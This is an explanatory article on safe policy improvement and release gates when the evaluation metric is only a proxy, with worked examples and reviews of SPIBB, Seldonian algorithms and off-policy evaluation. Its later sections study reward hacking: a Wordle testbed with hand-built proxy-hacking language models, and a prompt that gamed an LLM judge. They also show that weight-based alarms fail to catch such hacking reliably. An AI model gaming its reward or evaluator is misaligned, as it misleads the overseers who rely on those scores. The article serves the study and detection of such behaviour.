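# Safe policy improvement and rollback guarantees when the evaluation metric is only a proxy

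## What a promise of "no worse than before" covers

Safe policy improvement is a branch of reinforcement learning, the field of machine learning that studies systems which choose actions and collect rewards. It concerns how an organisation can replace a decision-making system already in service only when the evidence supports, with a stated probability, that the new one does no worse. *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016) considers a company, hospital or investor with a batch of records from its current strategy, and a manager who will not deploy an untested strategy without some guarantee of how it compares with the current one. *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) is motivated by industrial control, where experimenting on a running gas turbine may itself be unsafe.

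A promise of "no worse than before" refers to a metric computed from records. This metric is usually an imperfect measure of what the organisation wants. Some simple algebra, easiest to follow in an example, shows how much of the guarantee carries over to that goal.

### An assistant and its ratings

Suppose a company runs an assistant that holds conversations of ten replies, and users rate each reply from 0 to 1. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Here the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. The definition also works for smaller steps. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats the prompt plus the text written so far as the situation, and the next token (a word or piece of a word) as the action. The *baseline* is the version of the assistant that users talk to today, and the *candidate* is the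 version the company would like to replace it with.

The company wants replies that help the user, such as code that runs, medical advice that is right, and answers the user is still glad of a week later. Suppose an expert with unlimited time and hindsight scored how much each reply helped, again from 0 to 1. The total of these scores over a conversation is the *return*, and the expected return of a policy π is the *true objective*, J(π). Nobody can observe J(π) on the day of release. The company does have the ratings, and their expected total over a conversation is the *proxy*, Ĵ(π).

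Both quantities run from 0 to 10, so the argument below can subtract one from the other. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that such a difference changes with the units and means little without a common scale. Wahi also notes that the unlimited expert is an idealisation. In practice, a second set of tests or a panel of reviewers stands in for the true objective, and these are imperfect too.

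### The promise

In its usual form the promise is that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(candidate) ≥ J(baseline) − ζ.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) starts from a criterion of this form. ζ (zeta) is the loss the company will tolerate, in units of return. With ζ = 0.1, the candidate may lose up to a tenth of a point per conversation, and with ζ = 0 it may lose nothing.

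The number δ (delta) is the risk of error. If the company repeated the whole procedure many times on fresh records with δ = 0.05, it would accept a candidate that breaks the inequality in at most one run out of twenty. The 5% refers to runs of the procedure, not to users. Because J is an average over conversations, a candidate can satisfy the inequality and still do much worse than the baseline for a minority of users.

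δ reflects chance in which records were collected. It doesn't describe the candidate, which either satisfies the inequality or doesn't. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) treats calling a policy safe as stating a belief about it given the data. The paper's probability is frequentist, meaning that it is taken over repeated draws of the data. Laroche and colleagues describe their bounds as Bayesian, so the data are fixed and the probability is taken over the environments that could have produced them.

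Both versions assume that the future will resemble the past. If next month's users ask different questions or have different rating habits, the records won't represent them. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are then only approximate, and mention that companies commonly retrain their advertising policies every day for this reason.

Thomas and colleagues say their guarantee concerns the "true (unknown and often unknowable) expected return". "True" here means the average over all possible conversations rather than over the sample. The reward being averaged is still whatever the log recorded, which may not be what the company cares about. Petrik and colleagues explicitly assume that the true reward is known and that only the behaviour of the environment is uncertain. So when the recorded rewards are ratings, the theorem guarantees Ĵ(candidate) ≥ Ĵ(baseline) − ζ, where Ĵ is the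 expected return measured in ratings.

### From the proxy to the true objective

Write G(π) = J(π) − Ĵ(π) for the gap between a policy's true return and its proxy return. Since J = Ĵ + G for the candidate and for the baseline alike, subtraction gives

J(candidate) − J(baseline) = [Ĵ(candidate) − Ĵ(baseline)] + [G(candidate) − G(baseline)].

By definition, the change in the true objective equals the change in the proxy plus the change in the gap (the true objective minus the proxy). *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity for an agent that plans inside a learned model of the world, where the proxy is the return predicted by the model.

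In a hypothetical example, the baseline scores 6.0 points in ratings and 5.5 in real help, a gap of −0.5. The candidate scores 6.8 in ratings and 5.2 in real help, a gap of −1.6. Switching to the candidate raises the proxy by 0.8 but lowers the gap by 1.1, which leaves users 0.3 points worse off. A release gate (a rule that decides from evaluation results whether a candidate may replace the baseline) would approve this candidate even if its statistics were sound.

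The baseline's own gap did no harm. If users overrated every reply by the same amount, the two gaps would cancel and the ratings would rank the two versions correctly. Wahi makes the same point about a constant offset. A crude metric can therefore serve as a gate if its errors affect both versions equally. A much better metric can fail when someone has optimised the candidate against it, because optimisation selects for replies that the metric overrates. Wahi reports one such case from a production system that used a language model as judge. A revised prompt raised the pass rate for the quality of stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge scored highly, but the system's precision at identifying defects, its actual job, did not change.

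The company cannot see G, so any guarantee about J needs a limit on how far G can move. The bluntest limit assumes that no rating, in any situation and for any reply, is off by more than some ε. Over H steps, the gap of any one policy then lies between −Hε and +Hε. The worst case is the one where users underrate the baseline by ε at every step and overrate the candidate by ε at every step, so that the gap falls by 2Hε. Hence

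true gain ≥ proxy gain − 2H · ε.

Li and colleagues prove this. They count how often each policy is expected to take each action in each situation, show that the two sets of counts can differ by at most 2 per step in total, and multiply that limit by the largest error. No tighter bound holds without a further assumption, because the worst case just described reaches this one.

With H = 10 and ε = 0.01, the amount to subtract is 0.2. A proxy gain of 0.5 therefore guarantees a true gain of at least 0.3, but a proxy gain below 0.2 does not guarantee any true gain. For example, a proxy gain of 0.15 could come with a true loss of 0.05. The promise from the previous section also weakens by 0.2, so tolerating a loss of ζ = 0.1 in ratings means accepting a possible loss of 0.3 in real help.

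An error of 0.01 is also very optimistic for user ratings. The bound uses the *largest* error, so a single kind of reply that fools users completely (confident, pleasant and wrong) pushes ε up to 1, however rarely either version gives it. The bound then subtracts 20 points on a scale that only runs to 10. The amount subtracted also grows with the length of the reply. Li and colleagues allow up to 1,024 generated tokens in their training runs and count each token as a step. At that length, even an error of 0.01 per token would subtract about 20 points. They conclude that raising the proxy safely raises the true objective "once the proxy is accurate enough", but for long answers that conclusion depends almost entirely on whether the proxy is that accurate.

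None of this makes a small proxy gain evidence of harm. Zhu and colleagues state that failing to certify an improvement does not imply a loss. They also show that accuracy alone can't establish either one, because a tiny error can reverse the order of two nearly equal options and a large error can leave every option's value unchanged. The error has to be compared with the advantage at stake. Some bounds are less pessimistic. Those in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), for example, replace the worst-case error with the correlation between proxy and true reward and the candidate's distance from the baseline.

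### Too little data, too many candidates, the wrong metric

A measured gain in ratings can mislead the company for three unrelated reasons, and a bigger sample would not remove all of them.

Sampling error is the familiar kind, and the company can in principle reduce it as far as it needs by collecting more data. Suppose the total rating of a conversation has a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 conversations for each version, the measured gain must exceed about 0.15 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. With 4,000 each, it must exceed about 0.07, and with 100,000, about 0.015. Halving the error takes four times the data. The same inverse-square relationship appears in the guarantee of Laroche and colleagues, where the required number of observations of each action in each situation grows with 1/ζ². When Scholl and colleagues tested the provably safe algorithms on benchmarks,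 they found that the bounds became useful only with huge amounts of data.

Selection error arises when the company tries many candidates on the same records and keeps the one that scores best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports an experiment on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks assistants by users' votes. Two identical copies of one model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. A developer free to publish only the better score would have gained 17 points without improving the model. The same paper found that Meta had 27 private variants on the leaderboard in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

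More data helps less here than one might expect. As Thomas and colleagues explain, a test with error rate δ that examines two policies on the same data can go wrong with probability up to 2δ. Take 27 candidates, each just bad enough that it ought to fail, and suppose for simplicity that their tests are independent. At δ = 0.05 the chance that at least one of them passes is about 75%. That chance is the same for a thousand conversations as for a million, because a 5% test passes a borderline candidate one time in twenty at any sample size. A larger sample does make the wrongly accepted winner less bad, as long as the number of attempts stays fixed. What restores the promised error rate is discipline about how the company uses the records. Thomas and colleagues put a fifth of them into the search for a candidate, keep the rest for testing, and test exactly one. (Repetition over time has a similar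 effect. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*, corrected the bound for k successive rounds from 2δ to kδ, capped at 1, so at δ = 0.05 it is empty after twenty.)

Proxy error is the change in the gap, and collecting more ratings does not affect it. More ratings make the estimate of Ĵ more precise, but Ĵ is not the objective. Wahi counts as proxy error both the requirements that a metric omits and those it measures incorrectly. With 100,000 conversations for each version, the sampling error falls to 0.015, while the 0.2 from the worst-case bound is unchanged. A large sample can even make matters worse in practice, because it lets the gate accept a gain of 0.03, whereas a small sample would have kept out everything below 0.15. Gains that small are the most easily outweighed by a change in the gap.

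Data from comparisons whose true difference is known can help. Zhu and colleagues subtract two allowances from the predicted advantage, one for estimation error and one for the distortion of the model, and accept a candidate only if the result is positive. They set the distortion allowance by checking predicted differences against true ones in a calibration set of these comparisons. For the assistant, that would mean having experts score real conversations from several earlier pairs of versions, so that the company learns how far ratings have differed from real help in the past. The method also requires the new comparison to resemble the old ones, and it may well not if the candidate has been trained hard on ratings.

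### Fallback and rollback

When the evidence for a candidate policy is insufficient, the company keeps the baseline, even if nobody has shown that the candidate is harmful. This is called *fallback*, and it happens before release. The algorithm of Thomas and colleagues returns "No Solution Found" in this case. Other methods fall back only for some cases. Petrik and colleagues and Laroche and colleagues use the new policy in situations that the records cover well and the old one elsewhere. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) lets a learned policy decline to decide some cases, which then go to the baseline. Across more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, the safe version of that method kept its rate of wrong acceptances at or below 5%.

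Falling back to the baseline means missing some improvements, and a poorly designed acceptance test means missing many. Petrik and colleagues note that a common test compares a pessimistic estimate of the candidate with an optimistic estimate of the baseline. When uncertainty is high, this test can reject a candidate that is identical to the baseline.

*Rollback* means returning to the earlier version after the candidate has gone live. By then users have already received the bad replies, and the harm grows with every conversation until somebody notices. Laroche and colleagues argue for guarantees in advance partly because many systems run on separate devices that nobody can patch quickly, and because in crop management or clinical trials the outcome of a decision may take years to appear. A bad update can therefore do damage that rollback cannot reverse.

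Rollback also needs a metric to trigger it. If the company monitors the same ratings it used for the gate, the candidate in the example above looks 0.8 points better than the old version even though it helps users less, and switching back would look like a 0.8-point drop. For rollback to catch what the gate missed, the company has to monitor something the ratings leave out, such as whether users come back a day later with the same problem.

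## Testing a new policy on logged data before it runs

Off-policy evaluation estimates one policy's return from another policy's records, so a company can assess a candidate policy from its baseline policy's log without running the candidate. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas and colleagues used such estimates to decide whether to release a candidate.

The user picks a performance floor ρ₋, normally the baseline's return, and an error rate δ. The procedure then splits the log in two and uses the smaller part to search for the policy with the highest predicted return among those predicted to pass the coming test. If it finds none, it takes the policy with the highest predicted lower bound. It then estimates this single candidate's return on the larger part by reweighting the records, and subtracts a margin for sampling error. The candidate replaces the baseline only if the result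 is at least ρ₋.

With few records, the optimiser tends to find a policy that scores very well on the records used for the search but fails the test. Thomas and colleagues therefore search only among mixtures of the initial policy and a new one. If the initial policy takes an action 40% of the time, an equal mixture takes it between 20% and 70% of the time. They use cross-validation (fitting on some of the search records and scoring on the rest, in rotation) to set how far the mixture may move from the initial policy.

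### A worked example with two actions

Suppose the assistant can either answer at once or ask a clarifying question. The baseline answers at once 80% of the time and asks 20% of the time. The candidate would answer at once 40% of the time and ask 60%. Users mark each reply as helpful (1) or not (0), and for now we assume that each conversation has only one reply.

Importance sampling multiplies each logged return by the ratio of two probabilities: how likely the candidate was to act as the log shows, and how likely the baseline was. For a record τ with T steps and return R(τ), scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the weighted return is

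X = R(τ) · w(τ), where w(τ) = ∏ₜ π_candidate(aₜ|sₜ) / π_baseline(aₜ|sₜ), for t = 1 to T.

The average of X over the log estimates the candidate's return. The probabilities of users' reactions are the same under both policies, so they cancel, and the company doesn't need a model of its users. It does need to know the probabilities with which the baseline chose its actions, and the baseline must have some chance of taking each action that the candidate might take. If the baseline never takes one of those actions, the estimate is too low, which is at least an error on the cautious side.

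With 1,000 replies in the test part of the log, the sums might look like this:

| Reply | Logged | Marked helpful | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 800 | 400 | 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5 | 200 |
| Ask a question | 200 | 160 | 0.6 / 0.2 = 3 | 480 |

The plain average is 0.56, which is the baseline's return. The weighted average is 0.68, the estimate for the candidate.

Some of that difference could be luck. For the lower bound, the procedure uses an inequality from Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*. Cap every weighted return at some number c, and let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the n capped values. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's expected return is at least

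m − s · √(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c · ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)).

Capping can only lower the mean, so it never makes the bound unsafe, and it reduces the effect of a few very large weights. The procedure normally picks c on a twentieth of the test records and leaves those out of the final calculation. Here no weighted return can exceed 3, so c = 3 is enough. With δ = 0.05 and s = 1.04, the bound is 0.68 − 0.089 − 0.026 = 0.565, which is just above the floor of 0.56, so the candidate passes. With 500 replies in the same proportions, the bound would be 0.502, and the company would keep the baseline even though the candidate is just as good.

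The floor of 0.56 is itself an estimate, with a standard error of about 0.016, three times the margin by which the candidate passed. Thomas and colleagues also set ρ₋ to an empirical estimate in their experiments. The theorem covers only "no worse than 0.56", so a company that wants "no worse than the baseline" has to allow for error in both the baseline's estimate and the candidate's.

The inequality also gives a very conservative bound. Thomas and colleagues tried two alternatives, a Student's t-test, which assumes that the sample mean follows a normal distribution, and a bootstrap, which resamples the records 2,000 times to see how much the mean varies. In the example, the t-test would pass the candidate at 500 replies, with a bound of about 0.60. Neither method strictly guarantees the error rate, and Thomas and colleagues call algorithms that use them "semi-safe". In 100,000 trials on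 a skewed distribution, with a permitted error rate of 5%, the inequality never failed, while the bootstrap failed about 5% of the time.

### Why long conversations break the estimate

If the conversation runs to ten replies, each with the same two options and probabilities, its weight is the product of the ten reply weights. The average weight is still 1, but the mean squared weight grows from 0.8 × 0.5² + 0.2 × 3² = 2 for one reply to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 for ten.

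The *effective sample size* is the number of unweighted records that would be about as informative as the weighted ones. It is roughly the number of records divided by the mean squared weight, which gives 500 for 1,000 single replies and about one for 1,000 conversations of ten replies.

The collapse occurs because the log contains few conversations like those the candidate would usually have. Conversations with six or more clarifying questions would make up 63% of the candidate's conversations, but they make up only about six in a thousand in the log. Their weights range from 46 to 59,049, while a typical logged conversation, in which the assistant answers at once eight times and asks a clarifying question twice, has a weight of 0.035. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on a handful of records.

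A more timid candidate avoids this. If it asked questions 25% of the time instead of 20%, the mean squared weight over ten replies would be only 1.17. But the gain per reply would shrink from 0.12 to 0.015, and certifying a gain that small takes around 10,000 single replies. Nor does timidity help much when the steps are tokens. The same small shift at each of 1,000 tokens gives a mean squared weight above five million. (A different remedy is to let the candidate depart from the baseline only where the log holds plenty of data.)

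### The 2015 experiments

Thomas and colleagues tested the method on three tasks, all with δ = 0.05. The first was a four-by-four grid that an agent has to cross. The second was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. The third was a digital marketing task, built from a Fortune 20 company's data, in which the policy chooses advertisements for visitors to a web page.

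In tests on Mountain Car, the one-shot procedure ran 100 times at each of several log sizes. With 50 recorded episodes, the version with the strict inequality never changed the policy. It produced improvements with 900 episodes, or with 400 when cross-validation was added. With 5,000 episodes, all three kinds of bound led to an optimal policy.

They also ran the method repeatedly, collecting new data with each accepted policy. The bootstrap version certified improvements from as few as 50 episodes. Repetition helped because better policies yield data from better regions. On Mountain Car with 200 episodes, the one-shot procedure reached a return of about 0.6 with the t-test or the bootstrap, while the repeated one reached between 0.7 and 0.86. The method never wrongly accepted a policy on the grid or in marketing, and its rate of wrong acceptances on Mountain Car was under 0.6%.

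These error rates are encouraging, but they don't test the theorem. The proof covers a version that discards the test records after each accepted policy. The repeated runs used a variant that reuses those records, even though they had already influenced which policy ran next and therefore which candidate was tested. Thomas and colleagues argue that the resulting bias is small compared with how conservative the bound is, and their results are consistent with that. The marketing result also comes from only ten runs, too few to confirm an error rate of 5%.

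### Constraints that users write themselves

A higher average return can hide a harm that matters more than the average. In 2019 Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the test to any harm that a user can measure. They call algorithms of this kind *Seldonian*, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*. The user supplies a function g that is positive when behaviour is unacceptable, along with a tolerated error rate δ, and the algorithm has to satisfy

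Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is the policy that algorithm a returns from data D. There can be several such constraints, each with its own δ. For a decision policy, g is the expected harm under the candidate minus the expected harm under the baseline. The user only has to recognise a bad outcome in a record, for instance by scoring it 1 and everything else 0, and doesn't need to know which policies cause it. The 2015 method is the special case in which the only harm is a lower return.

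Thomas and colleagues give two reasons why it isn't enough to penalize the harm in the objective. It is hard to know how large the penalty should be, and an algorithm that learns from limited data can return a policy that does worse on the penalized objective itself.

Their main demonstration for decision policies concerns insulin. A bolus calculator tells a person with type 1 diabetes how much to inject before a meal:

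dose = (blood glucose − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR.

CF and CR are settings that must be tuned for each patient. Too much insulin causes low blood sugar, which can lead to confusion, coma or death, and too little leaves blood sugar high, which does damage over years. The experiment used a metabolic simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal trials in pre-clinical testing. On each simulated day, the patient used a random pair of settings from a range that a physician might have proposed. The algorithm could then narrow the range to one of 27 smaller ones, each covering a quarter of the original, provided low blood sugar did not become more common.

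This design avoids the long product of ratios because a day's weight depends on a single random draw of the settings, however many injections follow. The estimate for a smaller range is the average over the logged days whose settings fell inside it, with a correction based on an approximate model of the patient. The algorithm also puts an upper bound on the baseline's score to account for the uncertain floor. It divides δ among all 28 bounds because it tests every candidate on the same data. The bounds rely on the t-test, so Thomas and colleagues call the algorithm "quasi-Seldonian".

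Across 200 trials, at every amount of data from five days to a year, the algorithm never chose a range that made low blood sugar more common. It sometimes proposed a change after a month, and always did after about five months. The comparison algorithm, which penalised low blood sugar in its objective but had no constraint, often made low blood sugar more common. It needed roughly 75 days of data before its failure rate fell to 5%. Thomas and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten simulated adults, with 32 trials each, and the constrained algorithm's failure rate stayed well below the 5% limit for every adult.

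However, time spent with *high* blood sugar, which nobody had told the algorithm to limit, often went up. When Thomas and colleagues constrained high blood sugar instead, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in every trial. They confirmed that this was correct, since each of the 27 ranges either raised the time with high blood sugar or lowered the overall objective. With a worse starting range, the algorithm reduced both problems at once.

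They present this as a proof of principle, not a treatment. The method can only evaluate settings that somebody has tried, and the starting range included settings that often caused dangerously low blood sugar. Producing the log therefore exposed the simulated patient to some of that harm.

### Reweighting error and reward error

In the insulin simulation the log held a glucose reading for every minute, so the harm was there to be measured. The assistant's log holds only users' marks. Its certificate therefore concerns Ĵ, the return in marks, and the distance between the estimate and the true objective J has two parts:

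estimate − J(candidate) = [estimate − Ĵ(candidate)] + [Ĵ(candidate) − J(candidate)].

The left bracket is reweighting error, which comes from evaluating the candidate on data logged by the baseline. It shrinks as the log grows, and the lower bound accounts for it. The right bracket is reward error, the gap G from the opening section with its sign reversed. Importance sampling does not correct it.

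Suppose users mark 80% of clarifying questions as helpful because they sound attentive, but only 45% actually help. Direct answers are marked helpful 50% of the time and do help that often. The true return is then 0.49 for the baseline and 0.47 for the candidate, so the gate has passed a candidate that is slightly worse for users.

The weights themselves don't depend on the reward, and that offers a partial way out. If experts scored the same 1,000 logged replies for real help, the same weights would give an estimate of the candidate's true return, before any user had met the candidate. In the example the weighted average of the expert scores would be 0.47, and the baseline would stay. A Seldonian constraint can use such scores too, but only for harms that somebody has thought of. Thomas and colleagues say plainly that their framework doesn't address undesirable behaviour that the user never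 considered. (If a learned model supplies the scores, its mistakes become part of the reward error.)

### Can a failed estimate expose reward hacking?

Reweighting error grows as a candidate policy moves away from the baseline, and reward error often does too. A collapse in effective sample size may therefore be a sign of reward hacking, which means optimising a proxy until the true objective falls below the baseline's level. Roussel (2026), in *A gated Wordle testbed for hacking-vs-benign attribution from logs*, tested this with a small language model playing the word-guessing game Wordle. The model could choose among only 156 words, so Roussel could compute every weight exactly. The true score rewarded solving the puzzle in few turns. The proxy gave points for coloured tiles, and its most exploitable version gave more points for a yellow tile (right letter, wrong place) than for a green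 one (right letter, right place).

Roussel tried seven times to get a model to hack this proxy through reinforcement learning, and failed each time. Several attempts produced better Wordle players instead. One model trained on the yellow-heavy proxy solved 68% of its games, against 57.5% for the model it started from. In these early attempts, exploiting the proxy scored only 0.03 to 0.04 points more than playing well. Roussel then added up the points over all turns so that long games scored higher, which raised the advantage to about 1.2 points. During the sixth attempt, the model began to drag games out to an average of six turns, but the average was back to 3.75 by the end of training. The seventh attempt removed the penalty for drifting from the starting model, and the model still did not learn to hack the proxy.

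Roussel then built hackers by hand, training the model to imitate a scripted player that collected yellow tiles. The most interesting one solved more games than the starting model (64.5% against 53%) but took longer, so its true score fell from 0.245 to 0.207. A team that chose models by the number of games solved would have promoted it. An earlier hacker had shown a larger drop of 0.051, but Roussel withdrew that result after the drop disappeared in two replications on a less noisy test.

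For the off-policy test, Roussel logged 2,000 games from a baseline that had learned to solve puzzles honestly, with 15% random guesses mixed in. An effective sample size below 5% of the log counted as an alarm.

| Candidate | True score | Effective sample size | Words the baseline almost never picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline retrained with other settings | about the same | 64% | 5% |
| Degraded player | lower | 12% | 12% |
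| Strong improver | much higher | 3% | 1% |
| Withdrawn hacker | about the same | 0% | 12% |
| Three confirmed hackers | lower | 0% | 15–16% |

The alarm went off for all three hackers, but also for the strong improver, which had the highest true score in the study. It did not go off for the degraded player. The effective sample size measured distance from the baseline, and a policy can also move away from the baseline by improving. Roussel then compared the subtlest hacker with a harmless policy at a similar distance, using six statistics of the weights. All six differed between the two policies, but four made the hacker look more suspect and two made the harmless policy look more suspect. None tracked the gap between proxy and true score clearly enough to pass the test Roussel had fixed in advance.

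The estimates were good for candidates that the records did cover. The degraded player had an estimated proxy score of 0.365 and an actual score of 0.355, both below the baseline's 0.396, so the log alone was enough to reject it. Roussel cites studies at the advertising company Criteo and the payments company Adyen (the latter from 2025) that use off-policy estimates to weed out poor candidates before a live test.

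The table's last column, the share of words the baseline almost never picks, looks more promising. Roussel suggests it could help decide which candidates to examine first, since it stayed at or below 5% for every benign policy. The withdrawn hacker weakens that pattern because it left the true score unchanged but still chose such words 12% of the time, as often as the degraded player. Roussel also cautions that the evidence is narrow, since it comes from one random seed, one small model, and hackers that all exploited the same proxy.

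The sixth failed attempt trained directly on the exploitable reward, and its final policy still had an effective sample size of 48%. If reinforcement learning did produce a reward-hacking policy that stayed this close to the baseline, the alarm would not go off. The policy's estimated proxy score would probably be accurate too, and a gate based only on that score would let it through.

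## Copying the baseline where the data are thin

Importance sampling evaluates a candidate policy as a whole, so a few actions that are rare in the log can ruin the estimate. Laroche and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB). SPIBB changes the baseline only where the log has enough examples of an action, and copies it everywhere else.

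### The counting rule

SPIBB applies to problems with a finite number of situations, or *states*, and actions. The company must also know the baseline's probabilities. The algorithm counts how often each state-action pair occurs in the log and uses the same log to estimate a model of the environment, which gives each pair an average reward and a probability for each possible next state. Pairs with fewer than N records keep the baseline's probability. In each state, all the remaining probability goes to the well-recorded action with the highest value in the model.

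Suppose that in one state the assistant can answer at once, ask a clarifying question or hand the user over to a human, and that the model values the question above the direct answer. With N = 100, the rule gives this policy:

| Action | Records | Baseline | New policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 700 | 70% | 0% |
| Ask a question | 250 | 25% | 95% |
| Hand over to a human | 50 | 5% | 5% |

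The handover keeps its 5% however good or bad its 50 records look. Changing the policy in one state also changes the value of the actions that lead to that state, so the algorithm re-evaluates the new policy in the model and repeats the step until the policy stops changing.

A looser variant may lower the probability of an action with little data but never raise it. Laroche and colleagues have no safety proof for this variant, but in most of their experiments it was safer and performed better than the version with the proof.

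### How many visits the theorem needs

For the strict version, Laroche and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

If the new policy copies the baseline's probability for every state-action pair that appears fewer than N times in the data, then with probability at least 1 − δ, Ĵ(new policy) ≥ Ĵ(baseline) − ζ, where ζ = (4V / (1 − γ)) · √((2/N) · ln(2 · S · A · 2^S / δ)) − D. Here Ĵ is the expected return under the proxy metric, V is an upper bound on the absolute value of the return, γ is the discount factor, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and D is the new policy's improvement over the baseline in the model estimated from the data.

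S is the number of states, A the number of actions and N the threshold. V is the largest possible absolute value of a return. The discount factor γ weights a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so γ = 0.95 corresponds to an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) = 20 steps. D is the predicted gain over the baseline under the estimated model. The factor 2^S appears because an action might lead to any of the S states, and the proof has to bound the error for every possible set of next states at once.

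Take ten states and four actions, with V = 1, γ = 0.95, δ = 0.1 and a tolerated loss of ζ = 0.1. If the model predicts no gain, solving for N gives

N = 32V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) · ln(2 · 10 · 4 · 2¹⁰ / 0.1) = 1,280,000 × 13.6 ≈ 17.4 million.

That requirement applies to each pair whose probability the algorithm may change. With forty pairs, the log would need about 700 million records even if the baseline visited all of them equally often. At N = 20, the bound permits a loss of 93 points, although no policy can lose more than 2 because returns lie between −1 and 1. The bound falls below 2 points only when each pair has more than about 44,000 visits.

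If the model predicts a gain of 0.1, the requirement for the same ζ falls to 4.4 million visits per pair. Increasing the confidence by cutting δ from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the requirement by only a third.

Scholl and colleagues ran into the same problem on a benchmark with 25 states and five actions. The formula requires about 2.07 million visits per state-action pair to guarantee, at δ = 0.05, a loss of at most 8 points against a baseline with a value of 29.5. They print 1,832,114, which is the figure for δ = 0.95. They left SPIBB out of their test of the guarantees because it would have returned the baseline with any realistic log.

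### Average runs and worst runs

Laroche and colleagues mostly used thresholds between 5 and 20 in their experiments. The theorem therefore guarantees almost nothing about these results, and the evidence for safety is empirical.

The first task was a five-by-five grid on which a move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time. The baseline had a return of 0.4, and the best possible policy had a return of 0.6. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 random logs, trained every algorithm on them, and reported the average result over all runs and over the worst 1%.

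Optimising the estimated model without restriction beat the baseline on average but quite often produced catastrophic policies, sometimes even from very large logs. The baseline took some actions so rarely that even a large log held only one or two examples, and a lucky example could mislead the optimiser. SPIBB with a low threshold fell slightly below the baseline in its worst runs on the smallest logs (ten trajectories). With a threshold of N = 20, it was safe and still came close to the optimum on large logs.

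One competing method subtracts a penalty proportional to 1/√n from the reward of each pair, where n is the number of records for that pair. Its average performance was among the best, but its worst runs on small logs were catastrophic. It was also very sensitive to the size of the penalty. A setting of 0.003 worked well, but 0.002 gave much the same results as unrestricted optimisation. At 0.004 the agent stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, and ignored the goal.

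Laroche and colleagues then generated random environments with 50 states and baselines of varying quality. When the baseline was poor, unrestricted optimisation was safer than SPIBB on small logs and also did better on average, because almost any change was an improvement. When the baseline was close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms were safe in the worst 1% of runs. "Safe" here allows some shortfall, as the theorem does.

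The last task was steering a simulated helicopter, whose positions and speeds are continuous, so exact counts are useless. A neural network learned the policy, and each record counted towards nearby states, with closer states getting more weight. Over 300 runs, the unrestricted network did worse than the baseline on average and got the lowest possible score in its worst 10% of runs. The SPIBB version beat the baseline on average at every threshold from 1 upwards, and in the worst 10% of runs at thresholds from 8 upwards. No theorem covers this version, and its counts depend on a measure of distance that happened to suit the task.

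### Minimising robust baseline regret

SPIBB simplifies an earlier and more ambitious formulation. Petrik and colleagues consider every environment ξ that is compatible with the log, and look for the policy with the best worst-case advantage over the baseline π_b:

maximise over π: min over ξ of [ρ(π, ξ) − ρ(π_b, ξ)],

where ρ(π, ξ) is the return of policy π in environment ξ. The formula compares the two policies in the same environment. The baseline scores exactly zero against itself, so the best policy never scores below zero and is safe if the true environment is among those considered.

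The solution may have to randomise. In an example from the paper, one action gains a point over the baseline in one possible environment and nothing in the other, and a second action does the reverse. Neither action alone guarantees any gain, but choosing between them with a coin toss guarantees an expected gain of half a point.

Petrik and colleagues prove that the exact problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Even finding the worst case for one fixed candidate is NP-hard, because the same environment must be as bad as possible for the candidate and as good as possible for the baseline. The problem becomes tractable if the effects of the baseline's own actions are known exactly, and their approximate algorithm assumes this. They argue that the log contains many examples of those actions and that errors in estimating their effects tend to affect both policies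 alike.

Laroche and colleagues object to treating the model as exact for every action the baseline takes. If the baseline takes every action at least occasionally, they argue, the whole model counts as exact and the method reduces to unrestricted optimisation. With its counting rule, SPIBB forgoes the best worst-case policy but runs about as fast as ordinary planning in a model.

### A softer rule and a broken proof

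A hard threshold treats 99 records and no records alike. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replaced it with a budget ε for each state s:

Σₐ e(s,a) · |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε.

The error term e(s,a) is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records, so a given change in an action's probability uses half as much of the budget when the log holds four times as many records of that action. A policy can therefore change the probabilities of rarely recorded actions slightly, and can make larger changes as the number of records grows.

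Nadjahi and colleagues called the method provably safe, but the proof for their full algorithms assumed that the average uncertainty one step ahead is less than 1/γ times the current uncertainty. Scholl and colleagues refuted this assumption with a small example. Suppose a state has N records, and its only action leads to one of two end states with equal probability. Each end state then has about N/2 records, so its uncertainty is about √2 ≈ 1.41 times that of the first state. At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only 1.05. Scholl and colleagues also found no baseline and log that satisfied the assumption at any γ above 0.6 in the random environments that Nadjahi and colleagues had used.

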